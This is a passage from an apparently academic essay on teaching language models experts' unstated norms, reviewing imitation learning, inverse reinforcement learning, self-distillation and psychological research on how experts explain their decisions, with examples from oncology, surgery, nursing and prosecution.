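The expert may not need to supply corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can keep errors from growing with the square of the conversation's length, provided that training uses the logarithmic objective given above. The classic argument starts from an error rate per turn, while theirs starts from the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the conversation. Until the first departure the two conversations are identical, so this chance is the same whether the learner or the expert is speaking. They prove that it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long each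 one is. If training has brought it down to 1%, a 20-turn consultation has at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 bad turns on average. A 1% error rate per turn, by contrast, allows an 18% chance of a departure somewhere in the 20 turns.

The proof requires the learner to use the same weights at every step, which language models do. It also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, but no doctor does. With a variable expert, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length in the worst case, even if the expert corrects the learner. However, only variation that affects the outcome counts. A doctor who alternates between "I'm afraid" and "I'm sorry to say" makes the problem little harder if patients react the same way to both.

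The remaining condition is that the learner must be able to represent what the expert does. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when it can't, the error of a model trained to predict the next word, relative to the best such a learner could achieve, can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. Every training objective that adds up errors word by word has this weakness, including those used with expert corrections. A learner may fall short because it is too small, which a large enough model can avoid, or because the expert had information that the learner lacks. For example, if a doctor reacted to a patient's face, a model trained on the transcript lacks that information at any size.

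### What the transcript leaves out

Suppose two patients both answer "OK" to a doctor, who continues when the first says it steadily but stops when the second's voice shakes. Their replies are identical in a transcript, so the best a model can do is learn how often she stops after "OK" and stop at random about that often. More transcripts will only make its estimate of that frequency more accurate.

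The page usually contains something that correlates with the missing cue, and a model may rely on that instead. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, because the two nearly always go together in the recordings. When the model itself drives, it fails to brake because the light comes on only after it brakes. An otherwise identical model that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

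De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving-simulator results that fit this account. A model that could see the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than a model that couldn't, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions. A developer who tested only on held-out recordings would have picked the wrong model. Similarly, agreement with a doctor's or prosecutor's recorded decisions, even ones kept out of training, can overstate how well a model will behave when it makes the decisions itself.

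A doctor who slows down for a distressed patient tends to keep the slower pace, so a model trained on her consultations can predict her next turn quite well from her last one without learning to respond to the distress. When the model conducts the conversation itself, it might never slow down, because it has no slower earlier turn to copy. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several similar cases in robotics, including driving models that learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers still disagree about whether to call the cause causal confusion or a drift into unfamiliar situations, and the fixes that worked for one case have not been shown to work for another.

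The problem is worse when a model treats its own actions as evidence about the situation, an error that *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls a delusion. Suppose the oncologist mentions survival figures only after seeing a patient nod, and her transcripts don't record the nod. A model trained on them gives figures by accident in turn 4. In turn 5 it processes a conversation in which "the doctor" has just given figures. In its training data that happened only with patients who wanted them, so it gives more. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) proved that learners trained on their own attempts are better placed to recover, because they find out what follows from their mistakes. On several simulated control tasks, these learners used the history to work out what the expert had known, while learners trained only on recordings did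 worse with the history than without it.

Hidden context can also teach a model to invent facts. When doctors write a summary for a patient going home, they may include things they know from outside the medical notes. A model trained to produce such summaries from the notes is then rewarded for stating things the notes don't support. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) marked unsupported statements in 100 summaries by doctors. Fine-tuning the model Llama 2 on examples without such statements reduced the number in its own summaries from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary and kept the relevant information, so the examples evidently caused part of the problem, but not all of it.

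De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to vary one feature of a situation and see whether the expert's choice changes. If the brake light were switched on artificially, a human driver with a clear road would keep driving. They train a model to act under many assumptions about which features matter, then question the expert only where those assumptions lead to different actions. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. A developer could do something similar with a charging file by changing only the suspect's age and asking the prosecutor to decide again.

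Stating the reason for an action might reduce the number of examples a model needs. "I stopped because her voice shook" immediately rules out other cues the model might have mistaken for the reason. The transcript still doesn't record her voice, but a model that has learned that distress was the reason could at least ask a patient who types "OK" how they are feeling.

### Inferring the aim instead of copying the conduct

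Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert has a goal. The developer looks for a reward, a score for each possible action, under which her conduct would be the best available, rather than copying her actions. The developer then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train the model to earn that reward. The model practises on its own attempts, so it encounters its own mistakes during training. An aim such as "leave the patient in control" might also carry over to an ultrasound room where the oncologist's exact words would make no sense.

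An expert's conduct fits many possible rewards, just as it fits many possible norms. Even a reward of zero for everything fits any expert perfectly, since no other action would score higher. Methods that work in practice therefore add strong assumptions, as Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. One common assumption is that the probability of the expert choosing an action rises exponentially with its reward. Another option is to restrict the reward to a few named features of a response, as Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) do in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Naming those features requires some of the explicit specification that demonstrations were meant to avoid.

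Shenfeld and colleagues' own method, self-distillation, uses what the model already knows to interpret each demonstration. One model plays two roles. As the student, it reads only the case *x*. As the teacher, it reads the case together with an expert's demonstration *c*, and a request to answer in its own way. The student writes a response *y*, the teacher's probabilities for each word serve as a target, and training moves the student towards them by minimising

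$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

This average is zero when the student already answers as it would after reading the demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues show that minimising it amounts to a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the reward for a response is

$$r(y,x,c)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi_k(y\mid x)$$

with *π<sub>k</sub>* the current student. A response earns a positive reward if reading the demonstration makes it more likely. If seeing how the oncologist began makes the model more inclined to ask "How much would you like to know?", training strengthens that inclination, even if she used quite different words.

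Self-distillation outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in two experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. In one, they trained a small reasoning model on clinical questions with answers but no worked reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter, apparently because the model copied the brevity of the examples along with their content. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the responses' length. In the other experiment, they taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its pretraining. On questions that depended on the new facts without referring to them directly, self-distillation scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%.

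Self-distillation takes about two and a half times as much computation as fine-tuning, and it requires a model that is good at learning from examples in its prompt. In tests on science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. Today's leading models should learn from examples well enough to use it.

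Self-distillation also creates some hidden context, because the teacher has read a demonstration that the student hasn't. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed students opening their answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text in front of them. According to the general explanation in *DemoPSD* (2026), no student can match the teacher exactly as long as the hidden material affects the teacher's next word, and late in training, trying to match it teaches the student false links between the case and the hidden material. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review such methods in mathematics and warn that showing the teacher too much leads the student to memorise shortcuts. This complicates the obvious next step of letting the teacher read the expert's reasons as well.

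Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, raise a more basic doubt. They tested two closely related methods, in which the teacher reads a correct solution or feedback from running the code. On programming problems that three models had not trained on, one method lowered their scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward improved all three. In mathematics, showing the teacher the solution under the other method barely changed its predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues used a different method, and a worked solution differs from a demonstration of conduct, so their results may still stand.

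All these experiments used tasks whose answers a program or an answer key could check. For a tacit norm, the teacher's interpretation of a demonstration is the model's own guess at what the expert was doing. When the oncologist gives a man his prognosis, a model that already tends towards full disclosure might interpret this as an example of full disclosure and train itself further in the wrong norm.

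## Experiments on what experts leave out and what learners gain from words

A note explaining why a doctor stopped talking can help a model only if the doctor knows why she stopped. In the 1970s, programmers who tried to build software from experts' explanations found that experts often don't know why they act as they do, or don't say. Psychologists have since measured how much experts leave out when they explain their work and how much learners gain from those explanations.

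### The expert-system bottleneck

An expert system is a program that applies rules its builders have collected from specialists. MYCIN, an expert system that a team at Stanford began in the 1970s, gave advice on infections. One of its rules applied when a patient's blood contained a rod-shaped, Gram-negative bacterium that grows without oxygen and had probably entered through the gut. The program then concluded, with a certainty of 0.9 out of 1, that the bacterium was a *Bacteroides*.

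*Knowledge Engineering*, an account by the people who built MYCIN and an earlier chemistry program, DENDRAL, describes putting experts' knowledge into a program as the bottleneck in building one. The expert proposed a rule, a programmer entered it and reran some old cases, and the two discussed any that no longer worked. The expert then tried new cases until one failed, and they repeated the process.

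Part of the difficulty was assigning numbers to evidence. The team had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts wanted to see similar rules first. They found it hard to put a figure on a piece of evidence but could say that it was stronger than one sign and weaker than another. Prosecutors using the *Code for Crown Prosecutors* are in a similar position, because it lists seven questions without giving their weights.

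One way round the bottleneck was to derive rules from experts' decisions instead of interviewing them. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes a program that could diagnose 17 diseases using either of two sets of rules. The researchers wrote one set from plant pathologists' accounts of how they made diagnoses, and a computer worked out the other from a few hundred diagnoses that pathologists had made. The rules based on the pathologists' accounts needed more complicated logic. For example, mouldy seeds counted towards downy mildew only in September and October. These rules also separated crucial symptoms from those that merely confirmed a diagnosis, and the researchers assumed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two groups.

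In a test on a few hundred cases, the rules that the computer had derived from examples gave the better diagnoses. The pathologists' diagnoses followed a pattern that their interviews had not fully captured, but that a program could express as written rules. This was possible partly because people had already chosen 41 features of each plant and its surroundings for the program to consider, and there is no agreed list of that kind for a conversation about a terminal illness.

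Sometimes experts could explain each case, but nobody could turn the explanations into a general procedure. Commoncog's *Why Tacit Knowledge is More Important Than Deliberate Practice* retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein, who interviewed the officers responsible for interpreting repair logs for Israeli military aircraft. The US Air Force hoped to replace such officers with an expert system. Klein could complete about 80% of the forms by formula, and asked the officers about the rest. One officer explained that the damage to a plane couldn't have cut certain lines, because the plane was back in service after two days and repairing those lines would have taken a week or two. After reading Klein's report, the Air Force gave up on the expert system.

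The story is secondhand and decades old, but the officer's reasoning is clear. He gave Klein a demonstration with reasons as soon as Klein asked him about a particular form.

The history of expert systems is better evidence about experts than about what language models can do with rules. MYCIN could use only what its rules stated, while a language model can often fill in the gaps. But a developer who asks an oncologist to write a guideline may still get an account as incomplete as the one MYCIN's programmers got.

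### What surgeons leave out

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that surgical training relies heavily on surgeons describing what they do completely and accurately. Richard Clark, an education researcher, had already worked on a study that counted what surgeons leave out.

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers, each teaching a colonoscopy to a junior trainee. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, an interviewer reviewed the films and questioned each surgeon closely about the thinking behind the procedure. The researchers used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions (14 in some parts of the article),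 then counted how many each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

| Surgeon | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Mentioned the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% of steps | 50% of steps | 43% of decisions |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports similar figures for cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts who were filmed teaching the operation left out, on average, 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they covered 44% of the full list when describing the operation freely and 66% when prompted by the interviewer.

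The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic. A beginner attends to every step. With experience the steps run together and need little attention, and people can't easily report what they no longer attend to. Peterson (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise*, compares this to a driver turning across traffic at a busy junction. The driver has to choose when to brake, how far to pull out and when to go, but experiences this as doing the obvious thing. Peterson says experts in other fields often report that they make no decisions and just follow procedure.

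The surgeons in these studies may well have left out some steps because they seemed too obvious to mention, rather than because they forgot them. The colonoscopy list, for example, includes getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works. That list also came from interviews with the same three surgeons who taught the lessons, so the percentages show how much a long interview adds to a lesson, and we don't know how much both missed. The list for the airway operation also drew on interviews with three other surgeons, which makes it more independent, but some of the "omissions" may be differences of opinion about how to operate. Each study had only three teachers.

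The decisions surgeons leave out worry me more than the steps they leave out. These include how hard the surgeon can push the instrument without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure, which are at least partly questions of proper conduct. A film would show a model most of the steps even if the surgeon didn't mention them, but it wouldn't show many of the decisions, such as when a surgeon considers giving a drug and decides against it. The surgeons in these studies were already explaining what they did as they demonstrated it, so just asking an expert to explain as she goes may leave out most of the reasons a developer wants.

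### Reasons made up afterwards

Experts can also give reasons that are wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people misidentified what had influenced them. In one, shoppers picked what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of why anyone would make it, rather than by looking inward, and that an onlooker would often give the same explanation.

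Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In some rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only 26% of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned afterwards. When they missed a swap, they often explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

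Professionals can also be mistaken about what guides their judgement, even though they have more training and more at stake than shoppers or people rating faces. Chia-Jung Tsay (2013) gave musicians short recordings of the three finalists in classical music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Nearly all the musicians said that sound mattered most to their judgement. Those who heard only the sound did no better than chance, while those who watched silent video picked the winner nearly half the time. The original judges had apparently responded to what they saw, perhaps without realising it. Sound might matter much more when comparing a good player with a poor one, since the finalists all played superbly.

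These results are a problem for training a model on demonstrations with reasons, though less so for norms than for skills. Suppose a prosecutor drops a case partly because it is Friday afternoon, but gives the suspect's youth as her reason. Her note is misleading about her motives, but it may correctly state what her profession accepts as a reason for not charging. A model that learned from the note would learn a better norm than one that learned only from her decisions, which are partly influenced by the day of the week.

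The opposite can also happen. An oncologist who fell silent because she sensed that a patient was struggling might write "I always pause after the prognosis" because her training taught her to say so. A model trained to follow her note would learn to pause after every prognosis, whether or not the patient was struggling.

Other psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report fairly accurately on what they are attending to at the time, and make mistakes mainly when they have to explain their behaviour or reconstruct it later. On this view, an interviewer should ask the oncologist what she noticed before she stopped, and only later, if at all, ask why she stopped.

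### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview technique that focuses on what an expert noticed in a real case. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988, in a project with fire commanders for the US Army, according to Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. It has since produced some of the best evidence that people can put intuition into words.

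In the best-known example, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed nurses who looked after premature babies. The nurses sometimes recognised sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before laboratory tests confirmed it, but at first many could explain this only as intuition or experience. When the interviewers asked about particular babies, the nurses described concrete signs, including some that the textbooks of the time didn't list. The grant description on Grantome describes a plan to summarise such interviews in a profile of nurses' decisions and have experienced and novice nurses judge its accuracy and usefulness.

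Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the method to study how nurses spot necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the babies who develop it. The interviews took up to two hours each and went as follows:

1. The interviewer asks for one real case, in this study a baby whom the nurse had suspected of having the disease and who turned out to have it.
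2. The two of them draw a timeline and mark each point at which the nurse's view of the baby changed.
3. The interviewer goes back over the timeline, asking what the nurse was thinking, suspecting and judging at different points.
4. The interviewer asks for contrasting cases: a baby whom the nurse suspected wrongly, and one whose early signs she missed or put down to something else.
5. The researchers transcribe the interviews, note which signs the nurse was responding to at each point and how worried she was, and compare these across cases.

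Militello interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals and identified 117 changes of view. Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late, and concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses used the signs in combination. Almost every early sign can have a harmless cause in a premature baby, so a nurse who saw one or two early digestive signs, such as a slightly larger girth, only watched more closely. If two or more appeared together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, she would usually call a doctor or a senior nurse. If the abdomen was hard or discoloured, she would call a doctor at once.

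This is a short, usable written rule that the textbooks lacked. The nurses' knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, since they could state it once someone asked in the right way. But one item on Militello's list of infection signs is the "look of the baby", so the rule still includes some intuition that nobody explained.

Militello did not test the rule on new babies. The nurses already knew how each case had ended, so hindsight may have made them remember the early signs as clearer than they were. Nurses with one to three years in the unit also described much the same strategies as experts with an average of ten years. Militello suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn these strategies, but the interviews may also have missed whatever made the experts better.

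A stronger test is whether the expert's words help somebody else learn. Sullivan and colleagues knew of two randomised studies in surgery in which teaching based on interviews of this general type improved learning. But trained analysts need roughly 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expert work. A developer could save time by sending experts a questionnaire, but then nobody could ask a follow-up question about an answer such as "the look of the baby".

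### A minute of instruction on chicks

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, when the visible difference is a bump about the size of a pinhead. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers sort around a thousand birds an hour and often claim to have no idea how they decide.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the important area on 18 photographs. Looking only at the circled areas, they saw that a bump there was rounded in males and flat or hollow in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They then wrote a one-page instruction sheet on where to look and what shape to look for.

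People with no experience classified the 18 photographs, read the sheet for about a minute, and classified them again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Five professional sexers scored 72% on the same photographs, which showed unusually difficult birds. After the instruction, the beginners also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82. A comparison group who saw the photographs twice without instruction fell from 59% to 54%. The two groups of beginners came from different universities, so they weren't randomly assigned, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

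The minute of reading did not give beginners the full skill of professionals. Photographs handicapped the professional sexers, who normally press the bump to see how it moves and who reported a top accuracy above 99% with live birds. They estimated that they had reached 95% after two or three months, then spent years learning rare types to which the simple rule doesn't clearly apply. They had trained by sorting live chicks, which experts then checked, and nobody had shown them a diagram. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types with the important features marked would have sped up the later years of learning. Each page would be a demonstration with a reason.

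The instruction worked because the students could already recognise a rounded shape and only needed to know where to look for one. A capable language model can likewise already recognise many features of a conversation, so it may need only a hint, such as to check whether the patient has asked anything since hearing the diagnosis. An interviewer would have to find the right hint, which will be harder than it was with chicks. Sexers who disagreed could cut the bird open and look at its organs, but oncologists who disagree about a silence have no such check, so a researcher could write a plausible but wrong rule that no one could disprove.

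### Showing and telling

In experiments on learners, researchers can tell teachers the right answer in advance, which avoids the problem of experts being unable to articulate what they know. Theodore Sumers and colleagues (2023) did this in *Show or Tell?*, where people taught one another simple and complex concepts about objects, using either examples or language. In the first experiment, with 416 participants, language conveyed complex concepts more effectively than examples did.

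The second experiment, with 568 participants, tested why. The researchers hid features such as shape and colour from the teachers, so they could no longer write rules like "the red triangles are good". Teaching by language became much less effective, but teaching by example only slightly less so. Language had worked by giving learners the rule directly, while examples left them to infer it. This matches the earlier calculation, in which one sentence from the doctor distinguished between two norms when most consultations could not.

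In an earlier experiment (2020), however, Sumers and colleagues found that teaching by language suffered more than teaching by demonstration when the teacher and learner could not see the same features, although demonstrations were worse at conveying nuance. A model that reads only text has this problem with an instruction such as "stop when her voice shakes", because it cannot hear her.

The researchers designed these experiments around concepts that were easy to put into words. The results show that language is efficient when the teacher can state the rule and the learner can perceive what it refers to. A tacit norm by definition fails the first condition, at least until a good interviewer helps the expert state it.

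Stone toolmaking is a harder test, since much of the skill is in the hands. Thomas Morgan and colleagues (2015) taught 184 adults to strike sharp flakes from a stone core, as early humans did more than two million years ago. Some learners only studied finished flakes, and others watched a toolmaker at work. In other groups, the toolmaker could also correct the learner's grip, gesture, or talk. Each learner then taught the next person in a chain. Watching alone produced no reliable improvement over studying finished flakes. Active teaching improved performance, most of all when teachers could speak.

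The teachers who spoke also demonstrated, so Morgan and colleagues compared demonstrations alone with something close to demonstrations plus reasons, and learners did better when the teacher spoke. Some of the advantage may have come from feedback, because a teacher who talks can also comment on the learner's mistakes. The result doesn't transfer neatly to language models. Each learner had one short session, while a developer can give a model many thousands of demonstrations, which may make up for what watching lacks. A person watching a toolmaker must also translate what they see into movements of their own body, a problem that a model learning to write from written examples doesn't have.

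### Teaching without stating the rule

People pass on practices that neither teacher nor student can describe. A mathematical model of "tacit teaching", which borrows from statistical physics, offers an explanation of how they do this when the features of a practice constrain one another. For instance, a doctor who sits down may naturally speak more slowly, meet the patient's eyes and stop edging towards the door.

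Physicists describe systems of this kind with a formula such as

$$E=-\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is +1 if feature *i* is present and −1 if it is absent, and *J<sub>ij</sub>* is positive for features that belong together and negative for those that clash. The lower *E* is, the better the features fit. Because of these links, a teacher who corrects a few features can bring many others into line without naming them, or even knowing about them.

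The constraints can also conflict. Suppose speaking slowly goes with long silences, and long silences go with saying little, but speaking slowly clashes with saying little because the patient then learns almost nothing. No combination satisfies all three constraints. With dozens of features, there are many combinations that changing any single feature would make worse, and some of these are bad overall. A student who settles into a bad one will feel that each small correction makes things worse.

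The model therefore predicts that the same instruction will make some students nearly perfect and others disastrously bad. Models in which students copy their teacher instead predict a narrow range of mostly mediocre results. This prediction comes from mathematics, not from an experiment. Fine-tuning also adjusts a great many weights at once, which may let a language model escape arrangements in which a person would get stuck.

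A developer could train ten copies of a model on the same consultations in different orders and measure how much their scores vary. If the copies agreed with experts 70% of the time on average, all ten might be mediocre, or seven might be excellent and three very poor. In the second case, the developer could keep the good copies if the test cases were varied enough to identify them.

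## Measurements from recorded expert decisions

When experts explain their work, they omit much of how they decide, but many also keep records of their decisions, such as diagnoses, charging files and reviews. Researchers can use these records to test how much of an expert's judgement a formula or a list of written criteria reproduces. Psychologists first did this with one expert at a time, and Spangher and colleagues have now done it with the recorded choices of very large numbers of people.

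### A formula for a single judge

Policy capturing estimates how much weight an expert gives each piece of information, based on the expert's decisions. The researcher scores every case on the same list of cues, asks the expert to judge each case, and uses linear regression to find the weights that best predict those judgements. Psychologists call these weights the expert's policy.

Suppose a prosecutor rates shoplifting files from 0 (clearly no charge) to 10 (clearly a charge), and the regression gives

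$$\text{rating}=3+0.5\times\text{earlier thefts}-2\times\text{under 18}+2\times\text{vulnerable victim}$$

where the last two cues are 1 if true and 0 if not. The fifteen-year-old on a sixth theft has five earlier ones, and the shopkeeper is vulnerable, so the formula gives 3 + 2.5 − 2 + 2 = 5.5. The prosecutor may never have thought in these terms. The formula is a written rule all the same, and it supplies the weights that the *Code for Crown Prosecutors* leaves out.

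When the true answer eventually becomes known, as with a diagnosis, the lens model equation breaks a judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here *r<sub>a</sub>* is the correlation between the judge's judgements and the truth. *R<sub>e</sub>* measures how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, and *R<sub>s</sub>* measures how well the judge's own formula predicts the judge's judgements. *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it is high when the judge weights the cues sensibly. *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. A positive *C* means the judge has noticed something real that the formula misses. If the judge's formula replaces the judge, the formula's accuracy is *G* × *R<sub>e</sub>*.

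Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied this to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, and hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic. For the average psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R<sub>e</sub>* 0.46, *R<sub>s</sub>* 0.77 and *C* 0.08, so

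$$r_a \approx 0.68\times0.46\times0.77+0.08\times0.89\times0.64\approx0.24+0.05=0.29$$

which matches the reported average of 0.28 apart from rounding. The formula alone scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist loses 0.07 by not sticking to the formula and gets back only 0.05 from whatever the formula misses.

In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it came from. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time. Clinicians had thought this diagnosis depended on reading patterns across the scores, which a weighted sum should miss.

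### What the formula removes and what it keeps

Goldberg lists boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction among the reasons a clinician may judge the same case differently on two days. The prosecutor might likewise rate the fifteen-year-old's file 7 on Monday and 4 on Friday afternoon, while her formula gives 5.5 both times.

Judgmental bootstrapping means using a judge's formula in place of the judge. *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* (Camerer and Johnson, 1991) reviews research on experts who make predictions in fields such as admissions and clinical assessment, where a linear model of a judge often predicts better than the judge does, though the gain is usually small. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concludes that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong,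 2001) cites three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions.

Averaging many experts' ratings can work better than using a formula. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, higher than the typical formula. Fitting a formula to that average lowered the score to 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove.

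A formula fitted to a judge's decisions reproduces any mistake the judge makes consistently, and pooling the decisions of several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that a model of judges who share a misconception will weight the evidence wrongly. For example, a formula fitted to the decisions of the doctors who once withheld bad news from cancer patients would have recommended withholding it, and more consistently than the doctors did.

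Work by Robyn Dawes casts doubt on whether these formulas capture expertise. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he reviewed situations in which formulas with random weights did better than judges and even than models of judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. Equal weights can also do better than judges. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* gives a university admissions example in which an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and a selectivity index correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement.

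A formula can therefore predict better than an expert without capturing how the expert weighs the cues. Much of its value may come from knowing which cues matter and in which direction, and an expert can often write that down. The Code already does this for charging decisions. However, all these results concern predictions that can be checked against an outcome. If the standard is agreement with the prosecutor herself, a formula counts as wrong whenever it departs from her judgement, even if she was being inconsistent that day. The method also requires someone to turn each case into numbers, and there is no agreed scale for impressions such as how a silence felt.

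### Three models of the same choices

A language model can turn a text into numbers by scoring it against a rubric. Spangher and colleagues used such scores to compare written criteria with direct training on people's choices. They collected 2.8 million texts, with 317 million recorded judgements, from seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. About 16 million of the judgements are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals, such as upvote and citation counts.

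Nobody made these judgements for the researchers. An editor had put an article on a homepage, a programmer had accepted a colleague's code, or readers had upvoted a story. From these records Spangher and colleagues built 42 prediction tasks, though their main comparisons use the 28 for which they had all the models they needed. They built three for each task:

- **Programmed checks.** Programs examine the text, for instance by running a piece of software's tests, and a model learns to predict people's choices from the results.
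- **Checks plus written criteria.** A language model acting as judge also scores the text on criteria stated in words. For software, one criterion is that the message accompanying a change says what changed and why.
- **Direct training.** A language model with 8 billion weights learns from the texts and the choices themselves. One version also sees the criterion scores, and Spangher and colleagues use whichever version does better.

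Each model's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people passed over. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The *articulability gap* is the directly trained model's AUC minus that of the model limited to checks and criteria.

The articulability gap resembles *C* in the lens model, since both reflect something in the judgements that a stated formula misses. But *C* includes only what helps to predict the truth, while the gap includes anything that helps to predict the choice.

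### The search for criteria

A gap would mean little if the researchers had overlooked good criteria, so they searched for more with four automated methods. In one, a language model reads texts with their outcomes and proposes criteria, then sees the texts that were misjudged using those criteria and proposes more. Another finds recurring features inside a neural network, which a language model then describes in words. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and refined the wording of each criterion for the judge. For stories that readers had upvoted on a Reddit writing forum, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665.

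To estimate what they had still missed, they borrowed capture-recapture from ecology. An ecologist tags the animals in one catch and looks for tags in the next. If most of the second catch is untagged, many animals remain unseen. Here the animals are criteria. If *μ* is the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and *G* is now the improvement in AUC that the search has produced, then the missing criteria should add at most

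$$G\times\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For story upvotes, the later rounds added 0.015 and 36.7% of the last proposals were new, so the limit is 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009.

The calculation assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. Searches kept finding new criteria, but these soon stopped improving the predictions, which supports the assumption. The assumption would be wrong if there were even one powerful criterion that nobody thought to propose, as the shape of the bump on a day-old chick might once have been.

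Spangher and colleagues tested the limit by cutting off earlier searches partway and checking what the remaining rounds added. They state in a footnote that the limit held all 30 times, but their detailed results show that it held 18 times, with most failures in the early rounds. The limit failed more often when they added criteria that three other published methods had found. Scores then rose by more than the estimated limit on 10 of 13 tasks.

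Simple ways of combining the criteria worked as well as complicated ones, as Goldberg might have expected. On the stories, a weighted sum scored 0.658, and a more flexible method that could represent complex interactions between criteria scored 0.639. The choice of judge mattered more. On joke upvotes, replacing a judge of 8 billion weights with one of 31 billion raised the score from 0.679 to 0.752 with the same criteria. What a criterion conveys depends on who reads it, as with Ryle's chess maxims. Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.03 to their results, but today's leading models are far more capable than any judge they tried.

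### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

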